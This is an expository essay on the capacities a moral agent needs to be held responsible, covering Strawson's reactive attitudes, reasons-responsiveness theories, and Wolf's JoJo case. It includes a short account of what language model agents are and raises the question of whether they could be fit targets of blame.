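# The capacities an agent needs to take part in holding one another responsible

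## What holding one another responsible involves, and who is left out

Holding a person responsible means treating something she did as grounds for praise, blame, thanks or a demand for an explanation. Adults often do this to one another, usually in small ways. They resent a colleague who takes credit for their work, thank a stranger who returns a dropped wallet, and wait for an apology from a friend who forgot to turn up. But they do not hold everyone responsible. People don't generally resent a baby for crying through the night. A woman whose mother has severe dementia may be hurt when her mother calls her a thief, but she does not expect her mother to take it back.

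Philosophers study the practice of holding one another responsible under the name "moral responsibility". In everyday speech the phrase can also mean a duty, as when people say that a rich country has a moral responsibility to help a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets that use aside and discusses what powers a person must have for praise and blame to make sense. Ordinary adults have these powers, and most people assume that animals and very young children do not. Philosophers disagree about which powers are needed, and there is now also a question of whether AI systems that hold conversations, apologise for mistakes and carry out long pieces of work have them.

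### The trodden hand

Much of the modern discussion descends from *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. He began with what he called commonplaces. If someone treads on his hand, the pain may be just as sharp whether the person did it by accident while trying to help him, or out of contempt or a wish to hurt him. Yet he would feel a resentment in the second case that he would not feel in the first. Resentment is therefore a response to the regard or disregard for him that the act shows, which philosophers now call the agent's quality of will. Similarly, people feel grateful when someone meant to help them, but hardly at all when the help was a side effect of some other plan. An insult or a deliberate silence injures someone almost entirely through the attitude it shows.

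Strawson called such feelings reactive attitudes. Resentment and gratitude concern how others treat oneself, indignation typically concerns how they treat a third party, and guilt and remorse concern how one has treated others. They all rest on a demand that people show one another a certain amount of goodwill. For Strawson, making that demand consists in being prone to these feelings. Forgiveness belongs with these attitudes and requires a good deal of both people. The person who asks for it must admit that her attitude deserved resentment and disown it, and the person who grants it must accept this and give up the resentment.

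Some reactive attitudes are not moral blame. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, imagine a man who expects a younger friend to open the restaurant door for him, though no group they belong to has such a rule. The man may resent his friend for walking straight in, but indignation would be out of place, because on their reading it expresses a demand that a group backs and that its members accept as binding on themselves too. They tie moral responsibility to social demands of this kind, whereas many other readers of Strawson tie it to all the reactive attitudes. If De Mesel and Cuypers are right, blaming someone morally means treating her as subject to a system of mutual obligations.

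### Excuses, exemptions and the two stances

An injured person may drop her resentment because she accepts an excuse for the act, such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative". The excuse changes her view of the injury but not of the man who caused it. She still demands regard from him, and now understands that he never withheld it.

She may instead drop it because of something she learns about the agent. Pleas of this sort, called exemptions, include "He's only a child" and the claim that someone acts under a compulsion or has a severe mental illness. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gary Watson later supplied the two labels.) A four-year-old who bites her brother may well have meant to hurt him, but her age affects whether anyone can reasonably demand better of her. An exemption can be temporary. Strawson included people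 under great strain and people acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, of whom others say "He wasn't himself", though he spent little time on them. A rough way to tell the two pleas apart is to ask whether the agent faces the same demand for regard the next day. The man who was pushed does, whereas an exemption lifts the demand for as long as the condition lasts.

This contrast goes with another, between two ways of relating to someone. In the participant stance, one treats a person as someone who owes regard and can be the object of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. In the objective stance, one sees a human being as something to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. The objective stance can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, forgiveness or the love that two adults return to each other. Strawson observed that one can fight a person seen this way, but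 can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

People also take the objective stance towards ordinary adults. A manager works out how best to handle a touchy employee, or a tired husband watches his wife's temper as he would watch the weather. Strawson thought people could use the stance as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity, but he doubted that anyone could keep it up for long. So managing a person in this way does not show that the person lacks any of the relevant capacities. The stance bears on who qualifies as a participant only when it follows from a real incapacity for ordinary relationships. People can also combine the two stances to some degree, as parents do, shifting the mixture as a child grows.

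Strawson described the participant stance only loosely, as involvement in a human relationship. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, points out that the parents of a newborn are as involved in a human relationship as anyone could be, yet they care for and shape the child without holding it to any expectations. Parents who hear that their small daughter has hurt another child at daycare may worry about her, or about how they are raising her, without feeling resentment. Beglin proposes that participants treat one another as partners in a dispute over values, so that what one does can challenge or affirm what another cares about.

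Strawson's account of exemptions has a similar gap. It lists the people whom others exempt but is fairly vague about what those people lack. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, found only scattered hints: a grip on reality, an ability to reason with others, conduct that makes sense in terms of conscious purposes, and a "moral sense", meaning a susceptibility to feelings such as guilt. Most later work on the capacities of responsible agents is an attempt to replace these hints with a theory.

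### Cause, fault, liability and protection

Whether an agent qualifies as a participant is easy to confuse with other questions, such as who caused a harm or whether a qualified agent deserves blame for a particular act. A toddler who pulls a kettle off the stove may cause a scald, but nobody infers that she is a fit target of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She is a responsible agent in general, but she may not be to blame for the explosion.

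Legal liability also differs from moral responsibility. Courts can make a company pay for an accident that its driver caused even if no director did anything wrong, and in many places a dog's owner must pay for a bite that he could not have foreseen. Lawmakers choose such rules partly to compensate victims and to make people careful. We can therefore infer little about anyone's moral capacities from a finding of liability, and an agent with all the right capacities may owe nothing in law.

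Exempting a creature from blame does not mean that its treatment matters less, because it can still be a victim. People can wrong a baby, for example, even though the baby is not capable of wronging anyone. Onlookers also feel indignant when they see a man mistreat an animal, as Beglin notes, and they would feel this even if they didn't think the animal had duties to anybody.

### Three senses of being responsible

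Suppose Nora promises to drive her elderly neighbour to a hospital appointment. The morning is sunny, and she goes to the beach instead without sending a message. We can make three different claims about her responsibility, and one can be true when another is false.

Her conduct is attributable to her if it expresses her own values or character. It seems to, because she cared more about the beach than about her word or her neighbour's health, and those who hear the story learn something about her. If a hypnotist had put her in a trance and she had sat at home, they would not learn anything like that about her.

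Nora is answerable if the neighbour can properly ask her for the reasons on which she acted. The neighbour can fairly ask, "Why did you leave me standing there?" because Nora weighed one thing against another and can be expected to say how.

She is accountable if others may demand something of her and blame or sanction her for not doing it. The neighbour had a claim to the lift, so he may resent her, tell her so, expect an apology and decline to water her plants.

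Watson separated accountability from attributability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that saying what an act reveals about someone only describes her, while holding her to account exposes her to adverse treatment, which raises a question of fairness. Suppose Nora grew up in such wretched conditions that learning to respect a promise was overwhelmingly hard. Her morning at the beach still shows what she values, but it is less clear whether the neighbour may treat her as he would treat anyone else. David Shoemaker thinks psychopaths are responsible in some senses but not in others. As Russell summarises his view, their acts express their character and they have some capacity for rational judgement, but their lack of empathy puts them outside accountability.

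Philosophers use "answerability" in different ways. For Shoemaker, it concerns an agent's judgements about the worth of reasons, and it is a separate kind of responsibility with its own responses. Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use the word for something closer to attributability, which they take to be enough for blame. (Views on which an act that reflects the agent's own judgements needs nothing further to be blameworthy are usually called attributionist.) Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone deserves blame in the traditional sense, uses it for a form of responsibility he still accepts. Calling an agent "answerable" can therefore be a modest claim or a very strong one, depending on who makes it. Here it means only that others can properly ask the agent for its reasons.

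### Unfair blame and senseless blame

Philosophers who say that responsibility requires some capacity usually argue in one of two ways. One is the argument from fairness, which starts from what blame does to its target. People who resent someone withdraw some of their goodwill, and they may go on to reproach, shun or punish her. It is unfair to do this to someone for failing to meet a demand she was unable to meet, much as it would be unfair to fine a blind man for ignoring a written sign. In R. Jay Wallace's influential version, as Russell describes it, a person is fairly held to moral demands only if she can grasp and apply moral reasons and control her behaviour in the light of them. Gideon Rosen finds the same concern in resentment itself, which he takes to include the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. That thought would be unfair to someone who could not have recognised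 the reasons she ignored.

This argument depends on the claim that blame is a burden. Silent disapproval of a long-dead tyrant burdens nobody, and it is hard to see how it could be unfair to him. Similarly, if blame could not hurt an agent in any way, the argument would give little reason to think that blaming it was unfair, regardless of what the agent could understand.

The other argument is that blaming some agents makes no sense, whether or not it is fair. In Watson's version, blame communicates a moral demand, so it is pointless if the recipient cannot understand that demand. A related version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Neil Levy and to Shoemaker, concerns the act itself. It holds that blame is a response to disrespect, and that a person who cannot comprehend a norm may fail to respect others without disrespecting them. A two-year-old who laughs at a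 funeral, for example, shows no contempt for the dead. If this view is right, blaming her misjudges what she did, whether or not she could understand a rebuke.

The arguments can differ on when an agent needs a capacity. A man who knowingly cheats his brother out of an inheritance may have severe dementia ten years later. He was fully able to act well when he cheated his brother, and his act showed contempt, so the argument from fairness does not excuse what he did. But a reproach now would be a message he cannot take in. A woman of twenty who threw her grandfather's hearing aid into a pond when she was three would understand a reproach now, but it would be absurd to make one. Anyone who claims that a capacity is necessary should say whether the agent needs it when acting, when being blamed, or both.

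### Does the practice come first?

Both arguments presuppose a standard for who is a proper target of blame, and philosophers disagree about where that standard comes from. On the natural view, some agents simply are responsible, and people hold them responsible because they notice this. Angela Smith defends this order of explanation. In Russell's account of her view, judging that someone is at fault is different from blaming her, and blame can be out of place even when the fault is plain. Hypocrisy is a familiar example. A man who broke the same promise last week and is not sorry arguably lacks the standing, or authority, to blame Nora for this wrong, even though she is still just as much at fault.

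Watson read Strawson as claiming that people understand what a responsible agent is through the demands and responses that make up the practice of holding one another responsible, and that no prior fact of responsibility makes resentment appropriate. Wallace finds this plausible because he cannot make sense of facts about responsibility that are wholly separate from human practices and to which those practices must conform. He accepts that there are facts about responsibility but thinks they depend on the practice, which he takes to be organised around fairness.

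John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected that Strawson's account puts a community beyond criticism. If a community's practice settles who is responsible, then a society that blames a whole family for one member's crime, or treats grown women as children, seems to make no mistake. De Mesel and Cuypers reply that Strawson never thought existing practices were in good order. He called the reactive attitudes "a prime realm of self-deception" and allowed that people may have good reason to change or abandon some of their practices. His account also supplies a test, since resentment and indignation should respond to quality of will but often follow prejudice instead. A critic can therefore object when people treat members of an oppressed group as evildoers although those members have shown no ill will.

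The reply deals well with cases like these. A society that treats women as children violates the standard it applies to men, because the women understand demands and answer them just as the men do. The reply is less helpful in answering a critic who asks whether human beings should blame one another at all. Strawson held that the general framework of attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor permits a justification from outside, so on his view the critic's question is misguided.

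Some positions fall in between. Michael McKenna, whose theory Russell sets out, gives priority to neither side. He compares a responsible agent to a competent speaker, who can only mean something by her words if she can also understand how others take them. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, separates two questions: what conditions an agent must meet, and why people have the concept of responsibility. In a 1995 reply to a critic, Strawson answered the first without mentioning reactive attitudes. He said the agent must know what he is doing, be aware of other possibilities and choose in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences, free of overwhelming compulsion. The reactive attitudes help to explain why people care about those conditions and not others. Separating the questions seems a sensible way to ease the dispute, because one can check whether an agent has the listed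 capacities while granting that human concerns explain why they are on the list.

On a more radical view, participation depends on social position rather than on any such list of capacities, so an agent could become or stop being a participant without any psychological change. Beglin constructs this view from Hieronymi's work. It holds that people care about one another's conduct because of its social effects. A slight from an adult can weaken the victim's standing as an equal, but a slight from a child cannot, partly because society has assigned children a dependent place. An adult with psychopathy can pose that threat whatever capacities he lacks. Beglin is unsure that Hieronymi would accept the account, and he rejects it himself because it focuses on the effects of people's agency and neglects the agency itself.

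In 1962 Strawson was concerned with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. He argued that it exempts nobody from responsibility, because it does not imply that no one knows what he is doing or that everyone is deluded, and because not everyone can be abnormal. Russell replies that exemptions rest on incapacity rather than abnormality. Everyone could share an incapacity, and determinism might show that everyone does. In 1995, as De Mesel recounts, Strawson agreed with the philosopher Rajendra Prasad that one of his own arguments on this point was either invalid or assumed what it was meant to prove. Even if Russell's worry is sound, it applies to all human beings alike, so it cannot explain why people exempt infants but not one another.

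### What a language model agent is

A language model agent is a large language model running inside software that lets it carry out long tasks. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to continue a text. A developer sets the weights by training the model on huge amounts of writing. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, and identical copies can serve many users at once.

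Each user talks to the model in a separate conversation. At every step, the model processes the text so far, including its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies, and adds a little more to it. A correction from the user can therefore affect everything the model writes afterwards in that conversation, but it does not change the model's weights unless the developer later uses the exchange for further training.

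Developers also train the model to respond reliably as a particular character, an assistant with a name, a tone and professed principles. They do this by rewarding some replies over others, and some developers also write down the values they want the model to show. The character is much the same from one conversation to the next, although users can sometimes get the model to play a different one.

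The surrounding software turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The software returns the tools' results to the conversation and repeats the cycle until the task is done. It may also store notes for the model to use in later sessions, which is usually what "memory" means in such systems.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy its records, and the agent deletes the wrong ones and writes an apology. The weights, the conversation, the character and the software all contributed to the deletion. If the company blamed the agent, it would not be obvious which of these, if any, it was blaming.

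## Responsiveness to reasons

Most theories of responsible agency begin with the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. Suppose a nurse about to give an injection notices the wrong name on the vial, sees this as a reason to stop, and stops. Philosophers distinguish her receptivity to reasons, which is her ability to see that a fact counts for or against an act, from her reactivity, which is her ability to choose and act accordingly.

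People can lack either capacity. A delirious man who pulls out his drip may not grasp that he needs it. A woman with a severe compulsion may know that her hands are clean and still wash them until they bleed. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, uses the two capacities to explain a familiar pattern: healthy adults have them, children are still developing them, and some mental illnesses impair them. If he is right, the capacities account for many of the exemptions that Strawson listed without explaining.

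It is harder to say how much responsiveness an agent needs, since almost everybody acts on some good reasons but nobody acts on all of them. The most influential answer comes from Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*.

### Jones and Black

Fischer and Ravizza think an agent can be responsible for an action even if the agent could not have done anything else, although "I had no choice" is a common plea. They base this view on Frankfurt cases, thought experiments that began with a 1969 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

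Suppose Jones is deciding whether to sell a friend's secret to a newspaper. Black wants him to sell it and can interfere with his thinking. If Jones shows any sign of deciding to keep quiet, Black will make him sell. Jones wants the money and sells the secret on his own, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, and learning about Black would hardly lead his friend to forgive him.

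Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, describes a similar case in which a driver turns right in the usual way, unaware of a steering fault that would have sent the car right whatever he did. He guides the car just as he would a car with no fault. Fischer calls this guidance control, and he calls the power to take the car in another direction regulative control. The driver has guidance control without regulative control, and Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control.

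Frankfurt cases also affect how one should test for responsiveness. If the story had put his friend's life in danger, Jones would still have sold the secret, but only because Black would have interfered. This doesn't show that Jones's own deliberation was unresponsive to reasons, since Black played no part in what actually happened. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold fixed the process that led to the act, Jones's ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would have dealt with other reasons. They call this process a mechanism, by which Fischer says he means little more than the way the act came about. Without Black, Jones might well have kept the secret to save his friend's life. If so, his deliberation was responsive to reasons, even though he could not have acted differently.

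Critics ask how Black can know what Jones is about to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the resulting dilemma. If an earlier sign guarantees Jones's choice, determinism seems to hold in the story, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees his choice, perhaps he could have decided differently. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, replies that the remaining alternatives are too slight to matter. If Black watches for an involuntary blush, for example, Jones could at least have blushed. Fischer finds it very implausible that this mere possibility could make Jones responsible if he would not have been responsible without it, though he does not claim that this settles the matter.

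We can compare adults and infants without settling that dispute. Coates and Swenson (2012) point out in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* that philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility can still accept responsiveness to reasons as one requirement among others.

### How much responsiveness is enough

Fischer and Ravizza discuss two standards of responsiveness to reasons, one too demanding and the other too easy to meet. *Responsibility and Control* defines both. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests their theory against research on autism, illustrates each with a shoplifter.

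A mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if, in any situation where it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason and choose and act accordingly. Suppose a weak-willed man steals something, although his desire to steal is not overwhelming and he knows that stealing is wrong. He is plainly to blame, but the mechanism he acts from is not strongly responsive. If there is always sufficient reason not to do wrong, then nobody ever does wrong from a strongly responsive mechanism, so requiring strong responsiveness for blame would excuse every wrongdoer.

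A mechanism is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible situation where it operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the agent recognises that reason and does otherwise. Suppose a different shoplifter could resist his urge only if a sulky teenager were reading a particular novel in the café next door, which he would see as a reason not to steal. He passes the weak test, but this hardly makes him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. As McKenna notes, they saw that a longer list of such reasons would not help. A woman who would refuse to help a man only because he was wearing a Yankees cap is no easier to understand if a Beatles song or a smell of garlic would also have put her off.

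Their own standard, moderate reasons-responsiveness, asks more of receptivity than of reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out its two conditions:

- The mechanism is regularly receptive. There are possible situations in which it operates and the agent recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
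- The mechanism is weakly reactive. In at least one possible situation the agent recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise, and does otherwise for that reason. This reason need not be a moral one.

A pattern is required because someone who grasps a reason can tell how it compares with others, and knows that if it is sufficient, a stronger one is too. Todd and Tognazzini describe someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. He would have seen that $5 million was too much to pay, which suggests that he can recognise a reason not to buy. But if he would not have seen that $6 million was too much, it is doubtful that he understood what was wrong with $5 million.

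To find out whether there is such a pattern, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks the agent about real and invented situations, much as researchers have since questioned language models. The interviewer allows for the agent's values and beliefs. If a devout man says he would not work on the sabbath for any sum of money, she can follow his answers without sharing his faith. But the pattern must also be at least minimally grounded in reality. A man who thinks the radio is sending him orders might answer every question consistently and still not meet this requirement.

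Fischer says that a responsible agent must be able to recognise certain reasons as moral reasons. This requirement excludes agents who are sensible about everything except morality. Without it, a shrewd five-year-old who weighed up every risk to himself might qualify as responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza don't require a pattern of reactivity because they think of it as a general power to do what one sees reason to do. They call reactivity "all of a piece," meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. A single case therefore shows that the mechanism has this power. This weak requirement also lets them count weak-willed people as responsible, since such people often see what they should do and fail to do it.

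### A clerk at the shredder

Suppose a hospital clerk shreds a patient's file because he can't be bothered to carry it to the archive. We can test the deliberation behind this act by imagining the same deliberation in five situations, each with a stronger reason against shredding than the last. The table shows how three clerks would respond.

| Reason against shredding the file | Strongly responsive clerk | Moderately responsive clerk | Only weakly responsive clerk |
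|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague would spend an hour retyping it | Recognises it and stops | Recognises it but shreds | Does not recognise it |
| The patient would have to repeat a painful test | Recognises it and stops | Recognises it but shreds | Does not recognise it |
| The patient would wait another year for an operation | Recognises it and stops | Recognises it but shreds | Recognises it and stops |
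| The patient would get a drug that could kill her | Recognises it and stops | Recognises it but shreds | Does not recognise it |
| The shredder would start a fire and kill everyone in the building, including the clerk | Recognises it and stops | Recognises it and stops | Does not recognise it |

Suppose the patient actually had to repeat the painful test. The strongly responsive clerk would not have shredded her file, but the moderately responsive clerk would have. He still qualifies as responsible, provided the deliberation was his own and not, say, the product of brainwashing. He saw what the patient would go through, he understands that her death would be worse than a delay, and, as the fire shows, he can act on a reason when he sees one.

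The weakly responsive clerk does not qualify, although he too would have stopped in one of the five situations. He thinks a year's wait is reason enough to keep the file, but not the risk that shredding it could kill the patient. The patient might be furious with the moderately responsive clerk, but the weakly responsive one would probably just alarm her.

The middle column shows the minimum that Fischer and Ravizza require. Many ordinary people would stop at the second or third reason and would meet the requirement by a wider margin.

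### A blind spot

An understandable pattern can have gaps, since everyone misses some reasons. Todd and Tognazzini use this in a counterexample in which Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about yours. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

Fischer and Ravizza's conditions seem to give the wrong result whether or not Tony's pattern of recognition is understandable. If it is, he meets the conditions and is responsible for slapping you. If it isn't, he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain is a reason not to slap her.

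Perhaps nobody could be like Tony. If a friend admitted that he should have kept his promise to Jim but said he couldn't see why a promise to Jill should matter, we would suspect him of lying or being stubborn. Todd and Tognazzini find it plausible that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise the others of that type. But if Tony could recognise every type of reason except those to do with pain, his pattern would be much easier to understand, and it would still seem unfair to blame him for the slap.

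They also consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against what he does. This seems to be the right fix for anyone who starts from fairness, because the victim's complaint is about that reason, not about how the agent would have responded to other reasons. It also means that it might be appropriate to blame an adult for breaking promises but not for causing pain.

### The man who would leave only in a fire

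The low bar for reactivity has drawn more criticism. The American philosopher Alfred Mele imagined Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. His family have tried persuasion and incentives, but he recently missed his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of fire than of going outside. If his house had been on fire on the day of the wedding, he would have left it and gone to the ceremony. He would therefore react to a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation, so he seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for being responsible for staying at home. Mele finds it hard to believe that Fred is responsible for this, assuming that he is not responsible for having the phobia.

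Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but would not call him blameworthy. On their view, being responsible for an act only makes someone a candidate for resentment or gratitude, and resenting that person can still be wrong once all the facts are known. They want to distinguish Fred, whose fear is very strong, from people whose urges are literally irresistible or whose brains someone else is manipulating. They also claim that reactivity is all of a piece, so if the mechanism behind Fred's decision can react to a fire, as it can, it could have reacted to the wedding too.

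According to Todd and Tognazzini, many commentators have criticised that claim, and Fred's case shows why. Even if terror of a fire could drive Fred out of the house, it doesn't follow that love for his daughter could. One could reply that a fire would trigger a different mechanism, panic instead of deliberation. Fred's ordinary deliberation might then never lead him to leave, and he would fail the test, as Mele thinks he should. But this verdict depends on how one counts mechanisms, for which Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases, and Fred's case is not clear.

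Other philosophers would require more. McKenna suggests a more demanding condition on reactivity that is still weaker than the one on receptivity, although he concedes that it is difficult to say how much weaker. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues for a much stronger requirement, which it calls "regular reasons-responsiveness". In 2006 Fischer said he was open to a change of this kind. He suggested that one could think of an agent's responsiveness as a set of spheres, and that a reaction found only in the outer ones might not be enough for responsibility. He thought the main parts of the theory could be kept, so a defender of guidance control need not insist that Fred is responsible.

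Coates and Swenson treat responsibility as a matter of degree. In their example, Marcia promises to collect you from the airport but can't get off the sofa because she is depressed. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Both could react to a sufficient reason, since either would leave home to collect a million dollars or to escape a fire. For Coates and Swenson, someone is more reactive the less her situation would have to change for her to act on a sufficient reason. Presumably a much smaller change would have got Thomas to the airport, so he is more responsible than Marcia. They also grade receptivity, by how intelligible a person's pattern of recognising reasons is, and use this to explain why young adolescents seem less responsible than adults.

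This handles Fred well, because he comes out as hardly responsible at all. The moderately responsive clerk is more of a problem. Like Fred, he would change course only in a fire, but it would be odd to blame him less for that. That he would risk a patient's life to save himself a walk makes him seem worse. Fred can barely respond to lesser reasons, whereas the clerk seems able to but doesn't care enough. A list of the situations in which someone would act differently does not by itself show whether he is unable or unwilling to respond in the others.

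### Powers that belong to the person

Some philosophers look for the relevant capacity in the person instead of in the mechanism behind a particular act. Wallace, for instance, thinks it is fair to blame someone only if she can grasp moral reasons and act in light of them. He calls these two abilities "powers of reflective self-control" and treats them as general competences. Someone who gives in to temptation still has them, just as someone who speaks French can still speak it while she is talking English.

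Both powers concern moral reasons, and Wallace requires something that Fischer and Ravizza do not. Suppose the moderately responsive clerk could act only on fear for his own life. He would still pass their test, because he recognises moral reasons and would act on a selfish one, but he would lack Wallace's second power.

Jones can also retain a general competence despite Black's presence. He cannot keep the secret while Black is watching, but he still has the ability to deliberate about moral reasons and act on them, much as a pianist in handcuffs still knows how to play. So Frankfurt cases don't require us to test mechanisms instead of people. Wallace's approach also suits the question of who is exempt, since an exemption concerns a person's condition over time and not just the process behind one act.

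The philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin divide the capacity in a similar way. Their "normative competence" has a cognitive part, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against one's conduct, and a volitional part, the capacity to conform one's will to the reasons one recognises. They add situational control, an opportunity to use this competence without wrongful interference from others. Competence and control together give a person a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, which Brink and Nelkin regard as the basis of responsibility.

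Fischer and Ravizza do not require a fair opportunity. If a gunman forces the hospital clerk to shred the file, the clerk's deliberation may be working perfectly, and he may be responding to a very good reason. Fischer and Ravizza could call him responsible but not blameworthy, as they do with Fred. Brink and Nelkin would say that the threat deprived him of a fair opportunity and excuses him. Brink and Nelkin can also treat a crippling phobia as damage to a person's volitional competence, so what Fred would do in a fire does not commit them to counting him as responsible. Others can still demand regard from the clerk at gunpoint, however. So situational control bears on whether a particular act counts against a person, and normative competence bears on whether the person can take part at all.

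Fair opportunity may add nothing to competence and control beyond a name for having both. A defender could reply that it explains why the two conditions belong together, since each protects people from blame for wrongs they had no reasonable chance to avoid. In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) makes a different objection, that Brink's theory cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. A person may be capable of working out that an act is wrong and still not have done so. Her ignorance seems to affect how much blame she deserves, but it gives little reason to exempt her, because she has the capacity.

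It is still difficult to tell whether someone has a capacity that he did not use. When the clerk says that he just couldn't make himself care, Wallace's theory and Brink and Nelkin's clarify what is at issue, but they do not give his patient a way to find out whether he is telling the truth. She would have to look at how he behaves elsewhere and how he responds to criticism. McGeer and Pettit go further and argue that other people's expectations help sustain the capacity itself.

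On all these views the agent normally needs the capacity when she acts. The man who cheated his brother years before he developed dementia therefore meets the condition. Drunkenness is a harder case. Fischer and Ravizza hold that someone too drunk to respond to reasons can be responsible for what he does if this traces back to an earlier choice to drink. Agule rejects this exception. In one of his examples, a man spends days drinking and taking barbiturates with a gun to hand, then shoots a close friend while delirious. Agule thinks his theory can handle such cases if people are careful about which behaviour they are blaming, here presumably the reckless drinking.

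### Reasons that depend on a story

*Narrative Capacity and Moral Responsibility* argues that the skill of understanding and telling stories is part of being sensitive to reasons. Without it, an agent would miss some of the reasons that moral agents need to recognise, or be bad at weighing the others. Suppose a dinner guest jokes about how much their host used to drink. The host has been sober for six months, and his sister, sitting opposite, helped him through the worst of it. Someone who knew these facts only as a list might see nothing wrong with the joke. To see why it was cruel, he would have to understand how the facts fit together in the host's life. The proposal also helps explain why people sometimes blame someone less, perhaps because he was too young to see how a situation would unfold. But it seems best to treat narrative skill as one way of being receptive to reasons, not as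 a further requirement, because understanding a simple reason such as "That hurts" hardly requires it.

A related worry about the imagined interview is that the interviewer describes each situation, so she finds out only whether the agent recognises reasons that someone has spelled out for him. In ordinary life people have to think of them unaided. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* uses this difference to argue that some autistic people might meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions but not be responsible for some of their acts. The paper cites a study by Peterson and Bowler in which autistic participants were as good as others at saying what would have happened if some event had not occurred. But of those who managed this, only 44% could also work out that a character in a story had a false belief, compared with 76% in a typically developing group. Grant, Riggs and Boucher later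 found that autistic children did better when the story stated the false belief outright.

These experiments suggest that an agent can be much better at recognising reasons someone else raises than at noticing them unprompted, so good answers in an interview are weak evidence of what the agent will notice on its own. The experiments are far from showing that anyone is exempt. The participants were answering questions about short stories, and a person who fails to think of a reason on some occasion may only have an excuse.

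### Prudence without morality

Fischer and Ravizza's moral clause applies only to receptivity. A landlord might know that his tenants' safety is a reason to mend a leaking boiler, but never mend anything until the council threatens him with a fine. He would meet their conditions, and this seems right, because his tenants can resent him for understanding the danger and ignoring it.

Now imagine a landlord who responds just as well to reasons of prudence but never treats his tenants' safety as a reason. He keeps track of rents, fines and court dates, and he can predict what will make people angry. If the interviewer asks whether it would be wrong to leave the leak alone, he says yes, because he knows most people think so. It is not obvious whether he recognises a moral reason. He does if it is enough to know what other people would condemn, and his pattern of answers may be perfectly understandable.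 But if he must see the danger to his tenants as itself a reason to mend the boiler, he does not, however good his judgement is about everything else.

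## Understanding what matters morally

Philosophers call the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them as such moral competence. A landlord who keeps track of what people condemn, but never treats his tenants' safety as a reason to act, may lack it. Suppose a burglar leaves a house alone because a child is asleep upstairs. He responds to a moral consideration as such only if he is thinking of the child, rather than of the longer sentence a judge would give him.

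Many philosophers think that someone must be able to understand what matters morally to be a fit target of blame. If they are right, a shrewd and self-controlled person who lacks this ability would still be exempt from blame.

### The dictator's son

The best-known argument for the requirement comes from the American philosopher Susan Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. She imagines JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. JoJo spends his days at his father's side and grows up to share his values. When he takes power, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim, just as his father did. Nobody forces him to, and if he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a firm yes.

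Wolf aimed the story at what she called the deep-self view. On this view, a person is responsible for an act if it comes from his will and his will comes from his deepest values, or from desires he is glad to have. The view explains why a kleptomaniac may not be responsible for stealing, since she would rather be rid of the desire that moves her. JoJo has no such conflict, yet Wolf doubted that he was responsible. We can set out her argument as follows:

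1. JoJo acts on values that he fully endorses, so he has everything the deep-self view requires.
2. Because of his upbringing, he could not have come to see that those values are wrong.
3. It is unfair to blame someone for a wrong that he could not have come to see as wrong.
4. So it is unfair to blame JoJo, and acting on values one endorses is not enough for responsibility.

JoJo's childhood matters to the argument only because it left him unable to see what is right and wrong. A man with kind parents would also be excused if a brain injury had destroyed the same ability. Wolf required people to be sane, but not to create their own values, which nobody can do. She adapted her sense of sanity from the M'Naghten Rules, an English legal test of whether the accused knew what he was doing and knew that it was wrong. For Wolf, a sane person is able to "recognize and appreciate the world for what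 it is", which includes seeing what is right and wrong.

She also applied the argument to real people. Slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists may have held mistaken values that they could not help having, and to that extent she thought them less than fully responsible. Many readers will doubt the argument for this reason. But it is hard to show that such people could not have known better, since slaveholders lived among the people they were hurting and some of their neighbours changed their minds.

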